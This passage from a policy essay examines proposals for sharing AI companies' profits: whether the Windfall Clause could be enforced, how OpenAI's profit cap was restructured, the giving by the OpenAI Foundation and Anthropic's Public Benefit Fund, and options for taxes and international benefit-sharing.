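Careful drafters would forbid such a sale, but the distributor might get little by suing over it. Under English law, for example, a party can recover only losses that both sides could have regarded as not unlikely when they signed, and it recovers nothing for a lost chance that the court considers remote speculation. The firm could cite its directors' own reason for signing, which was that a windfall was extremely improbable. That improbability makes the promise lawful for the directors, but it may also mean that the firm owes little in damages for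 breaking it.

A court can sometimes order a party to carry out a contract instead of paying damages. English judges are unlikely to do so when money would be adequate compensation or when the promise was only a gift, and they will not force a firm to break a second contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. A firm close to a windfall may therefore prefer to break its promise and risk a lawsuit. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that a court would make it pay the full $488 billion, breaking the promise costs it about $293 billion on average, plus legal fees.

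The Clause is easier to enforce once the profits have arrived, because the formula then gives the exact amount owed. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that American courts have traditionally enforced promises to charities, and that the Clause becomes an ordinary contract if the distributor promises something in return, such as publicising the firm's generosity. The drafters could appoint experts to set the damages for an early breach, though the firm would presumably insist on including some who doubt that a windfall is coming. Promising shares instead of cash might also help, since courts are more willing to order a firm to hand over something unique.

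The parties could also choose a country whose law suits the Clause better. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an online analysis of the Clause in English law, treats this option as modestly good news. But the firm has a say in the choice, and a firm that wanted a way out of the Clause could insist on a country with a weak legal system.

### Investment and competition

Investors may prefer a firm that has not signed, because they would keep more of its profits if it earned a windfall. The Clause would then handicap the more public-spirited companies. In the Clause's 20% bracket, with American federal tax at 21% and no deduction for the payments, shareholders would keep 59 cents of each extra dollar of profit. A donation of 3% of net profit would hardly affect investors' decisions.

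O'Keefe and colleagues reply that windfall profits are so unlikely that they make up very little of a firm's present value, though they also cite evidence that venture capital returns come disproportionately from a few enormous successes. They propose that the firm give the distributor shares and offer new investors preferred shares with a prior claim on the windfall. This would make it easier to raise money but leave less for the distributor, because the new investors would be paid first. They concede that the Clause may not be worth pursuing if it cannot avoid distorting investment.

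Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, are more optimistic about competition. They extend a mathematical model in which firms race to build transformative AI and are under strong pressure to deploy it before it is safe. In their version, firms can join a Clause if they have a reason to join and believe each other's promises. They find that joining benefits firms in a wide range of scenarios, and that firms join more often when the race is more dangerous. Firms also rarely want to withdraw after learning how capable their rivals are.

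A likely explanation is that a firm that must give away part of the prize has less reason to take risks to win it, and a safer race benefits every competitor. If so, firms may have a reason to sign that the expected-cost argument leaves out and that remains as the windfall gets closer. But each firm would have to trust the others to pay, which brings back the problem of weak remedies. Genomics companies had no similar reason to adopt the HUGO percentage, because a company that lost the race for a gene might lose a patent but had little to fear from its rival's haste.

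## Pledges and proposals for sharing AI profits up to 2026

No genomics company is known to have paid the percentage of profits that HUGO recommended, but OpenAI and Anthropic have set aside shares worth tens of billions of dollars for public benefit. The large commitments they published in 2025 and 2026 are not Windfall Clauses, because neither company promised a fraction of its future profits.

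### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI once had something close to a windfall clause. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money for computing power. OpenAI (2019) announced that first-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and that anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million could collect $1 billion before the nonprofit received anything from that stake. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated later caps investor by investor, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits".

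Investors had to sign agreements accepting the cap, but OpenAI had warned from the start that it might change the arrangement "as the world changes". It did so in October 2025, after almost a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the new arrangement, set out in OpenAI's *Our structure*, everyone holds ordinary stock with no limit on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and still appoints the company's directors. It also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

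The blogger Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, objects that the nonprofit had held the bulk of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. Whether 26% was a bad trade depends on how likely an enormous success is. Suppose that the caps of all the investors added up to $1 trillion:

| Final value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
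|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

If these were the only two possible outcomes, the cap would be worth more on average whenever the larger outcome had more than about a 4.6% chance. The warrant narrows the gap, but OpenAI describes the extra shares only as "significant". The nonprofit thus gave up most of its claim on a windfall for a stake that has value even if no windfall occurs.

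OpenAI said the new structure would help it raise capital. O'Keefe and colleagues had worried that investors would avoid a firm that promised to give away its windfall, and predicted that firms would become less willing to make such promises as a windfall came closer. The history of the cap fits both the worry and the prediction.

### What the OpenAI Foundation has paid

In *Built to benefit everyone*, the OpenAI Foundation's chair announced that the foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but gave no timetable (Taylor, 2025). In March 2026, the foundation promised to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. The Next Web describes this spending as an early part of the $25 billion (*The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*).

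The OpenAI Foundation's holdings were worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing obtained by The New York Times and summarised in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It awarded about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.025% of its holdings, though it had received its stake only in October. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026).

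The OpenAI Foundation counts as a public charity, so it is exempt from the rule that American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year, Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*. A 5% payout would be more than $8 billion. At the time of the restructuring, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Such directors may hesitate to sell a large block of shares if the sale would lower the price. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the attorneys general acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest when they approved the restructuring.

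The OpenAI Foundation's community grants have stayed in the United States. The 2025 grants went to 208 American nonprofits, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced a second round of $50 million for 163 organisations in 35 states and Washington, D.C. Its science grants also benefit researchers abroad. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million for scientific data that researchers can use widely. As with the public genome sequence, a laboratory in a poor country may use the data, but companies in rich countries are better placed to turn it into drugs.

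### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledges

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced that the company would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic listed on the stock market a month later, at a value of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) reports that the stake was worth about $74 billion on 23 November.

The board may add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline. If the value rose from $1.5 trillion to $2.25 trillion and the board added the shares, the fund's stake would grow from $75 billion to $157.5 billion. That gain would be 11% of the increase in value, compared with 5% if the board added nothing. The public's share would rise with the company's success, as under the Windfall Clause, but only if the board added shares.

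The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form so that it could give in different ways, including direct payments to particular groups of people. But Anthropic therefore still controls the shares, and no outside recipient seems to have a right to demand them. The Windfall Clause would give that right to a separate distributor. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that, as of October, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. In late November, Anthropic had still not announced a timetable for payments.

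Anthropic also matches shares that its employees pledge to charity, three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which Anthropic would match with about $53 billion at $95 a share. Most of this money is unavailable before spring 2027 because early shareholders are not yet allowed to sell. Some will then go into donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors can recommend grants whenever they like, so working charities may wait much longer.

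Anthropic's seven founders made their own pledge in January 2026, separate from the company's promises, to give away 80% of their wealth. Fortune (2026) put that wealth at about $3.7 billion each, making the pledge worth about $21 billion. By November the founders were describing the pledge as 80% of their Anthropic shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

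This is more than the company's fund, but Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing for the listing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so a founder who changes course breaks no contract. However, a personal gift avoids the legal problem that O'Keefe and colleagues spent so much effort on, since founders who give away their own shares do not have to justify the gift to other shareholders.

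Anthropic says the fund and the earlier pledges together commit roughly 20% of its shares. That total presumably includes the founders' pledges, in which case more than a third of it is revocable. Anthropic has also pledged $50 million in cash for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to recipients such as a food bank, a winter shelter and a firefighters' toy programme.

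### High revenue and little profit

Annual profit can be a poor measure of an AI company's success. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion but an accounting loss of about $80 billion. The loss arose because the company's rising share value increased the value of notes it had issued to investors, who were in effect already shareholders.

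Under the HUGO committee's recommendation, a company with that loss would give nothing. If the cash flow is used as a rough substitute for profit, 1 to 3% would be $39 million to $117 million for the half-year. The Windfall Clause would yield nothing on either measure, since even in 2018 a firm would have owed nothing on profits below $86 billion. A 3% levy would raise the $74 billion that Anthropic put into its fund only if profits reached almost $2.5 trillion.

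Shares can raise money before profits arrive because investors will pay now for profits they expect later. But the recipient bears the risk that investors are wrong. On its second day of trading, Anthropic's stock fell 8.5%, cutting the value of the fund's stake by about $7 billion. A fund that holds its shares for decades depends on profits almost as much as the HUGO percentage does. To raise money whether or not the profits come, it has to sell some shares early, and selling too many at once would push down the price.

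### Taxes and public ownership

Under the company pledges, the donors decide who benefits. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on governments to tax AI companies or raise the capital gains tax to fund a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also mentions "sovereign wealth models" and "equity-sharing mechanisms" as possible responses to unprecedented unemployment, though the company says it is less certain about the right answers there. These proposals don't specify rates, so the calculations below use HUGO's 1 to 3%.

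A tax on revenue is the easiest to calculate. OpenAI was taking in about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to a report linked from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Whether or not it made a profit, it would owe $500 million to $1.5 billion a year at a rate of 1 to 3%, or $50 million at the Cali Fund's 0.1%. A company making a loss might pass the cost on to its customers. A government could instead tax usage by charging a fixed amount for each unit of text a model processes. This charge would fall hardest on cheap models and become a larger part of the price as AI got cheaper.

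A government could also collect a tax in shares. If Anthropic had to issue new shares to the government each year equal to 1% of its existing shares, the first year's payment would be worth about $15 billion at the price on 23 November. After ten years the government would own about 9.5% of the company if it sold none of its shares. The company would not need cash to pay the tax, and tax officials would not need to value the company, which is an advantage for firms not listed on a stock market. Existing shareholders would bear the cost because they would own a smaller portion of the company. The government would also own part of an industry it regulates, and might regulate companies less strictly if their share price affected its budget.

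A public wealth fund, which is state-owned and invests on behalf of citizens, could hold these shares. It could also buy AI shares with ordinary tax money, but that would share much less of the wealth. Five percent of Anthropic would cost about $74 billion, and the sellers would get full value, so citizens would gain only if the shares later did better than other investments.

The promises and taxes compare as follows on the questions that the HUGO percentage raises:

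| | Binding? | Can it pay before profits? | Who receives the money? | Does it cross borders? | Who can change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2019 cap | Yes, on investors | Only after very large returns | The nonprofit | The nonprofit's choice | OpenAI, which replaced it in 2025 |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | The foundation owns the shares, but the pace of giving is open | Yes | Grantees it selects | Partly | Its board decides how much to give and when |
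| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic has contributed the shares, but has set no payments | Yes | Undecided | Undecided | Anthropic |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | No | Yes, once they can sell or give shares | Undecided | Undecided | Each founder |
| A tax on revenue or in shares | Yes, once it is law | Yes | The government | Only if the government spends abroad | The legislature |

The main strength of taxes is that they can be enforced, and their main weakness is that they share little money across borders. An American tax on OpenAI would probably benefit mainly Americans, and O'Keefe and colleagues preferred a private promise because of this problem. A revenue tax is a little better than a share tax here because other countries could tax the company's sales to their own residents, but a country whose people cannot afford AI subscriptions would still collect very little.

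### The training-data argument

OpenAI appeals to its mission to benefit all of humanity, which it chose for itself. A more demanding argument is that AI companies owe a share of their profits to the people who made the enormous quantities of writing, code and images their models learn from, or to humanity as a whole. This resembles the HUGO committee's claim that the genome belongs to everyone.

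The argument about training data better explains who should pay. The fact that people share a genome does not explain why drug companies in particular should pay, but AI companies have used what people made and would have no product without it. Their models may also harm those people, since a model trained on translators' work can replace translators.

The written record is a weaker basis than the human genome for giving everyone a share of the profits. People have nearly the same genome, but they have contributed very unequally to the written record. A programmer who published code for twenty years contributed a lot, while a farmer who has never been online contributed almost nothing directly. Paying people by contribution would therefore send most of the money to people in rich countries. Much of the material also has owners, who may reasonably want a licence fee rather than a donation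 to humanity.

One answer is that authors and programmers also relied on languages, mathematics and science inherited from earlier people. Nobody alive has a special claim to this inheritance, so the farmer's claim is as strong as theirs. But every school, newspaper and engineering firm relies on it too, so the argument applies to them as well as to AI companies. AI companies could also reply, as genomics companies could, that the inheritance remains available to everyone and that they paid for the computers and the research.

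A third ground is the harm that AI may do to workers. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) argues that if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour, the central challenge will be "making sure the gains are widely shared". Such harm is a stronger basis for payment because it identifies the companies that profit and the people who lose, without anyone having to work out who wrote what. It justifies a tax better than it justifies a gift, since people who have lost their wages need a regular income that does not depend on a founder's plans or a share price. It also covers workers abroad, although their governments may be unable to tax the company responsible.

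### Sharing access as well as money

The Centre for the Governance of AI, where researchers had developed the Windfall Clause, later took a broader view. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) considers three things that countries and companies could share: the resources for building AI, such as data and computing power; access to finished systems; and money, through cash transfers, shares in AI companies or a global development fund. The HUGO committee had taken a similarly broad view of benefits.

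For a poor country, access to AI might be worth more than a small payment. A good medical model could help clinics that have few doctors, but only if they have electricity, computers and an internet connection. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend paying for basic digital infrastructure and useful applications now, as promising, low-risk steps. They take seriously the objection that the market may spread AI without special effort, since people in most countries can already use the leading chatbots. They also warn that sharing the most capable systems could put dangerous abilities in more hands. Access should not replace cash, partly because cash carries much less of that danger.

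Dennis and colleagues also see benefit-sharing as a bargaining tool, because countries that lead in AI could offer access to those that agree to follow safety rules. WHO's influenza network similarly gets companies to pay by controlling something they need. But with AI, rich countries and their companies control the scarce resource, and the countries hoping for benefits must accept their terms. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that powerful states could use this leverage to coerce weaker ones.

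Wiaterek and Snoeij's main criticism in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025) is that "sharing" can amount to dependence on the United States or China, and that talk of benefits obscures the "extractive roots" of the profits. They point out that poorer countries have usually received little in return for access to their genetic resources, and the Cali Fund's receipts since then support their pessimism. Both later contributed to *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), which combines redistribution of money with technology transfer and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities.

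Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that countries with large markets should bargain for better terms, and give India, OpenAI's second-largest market, as an example. India could require local investment or technology transfer in exchange for access to its customers. Indonesia used similar leverage when it withheld flu samples. But a small, poor country with few paying customers has much less to withhold, unless it can negotiate as part of a larger group.
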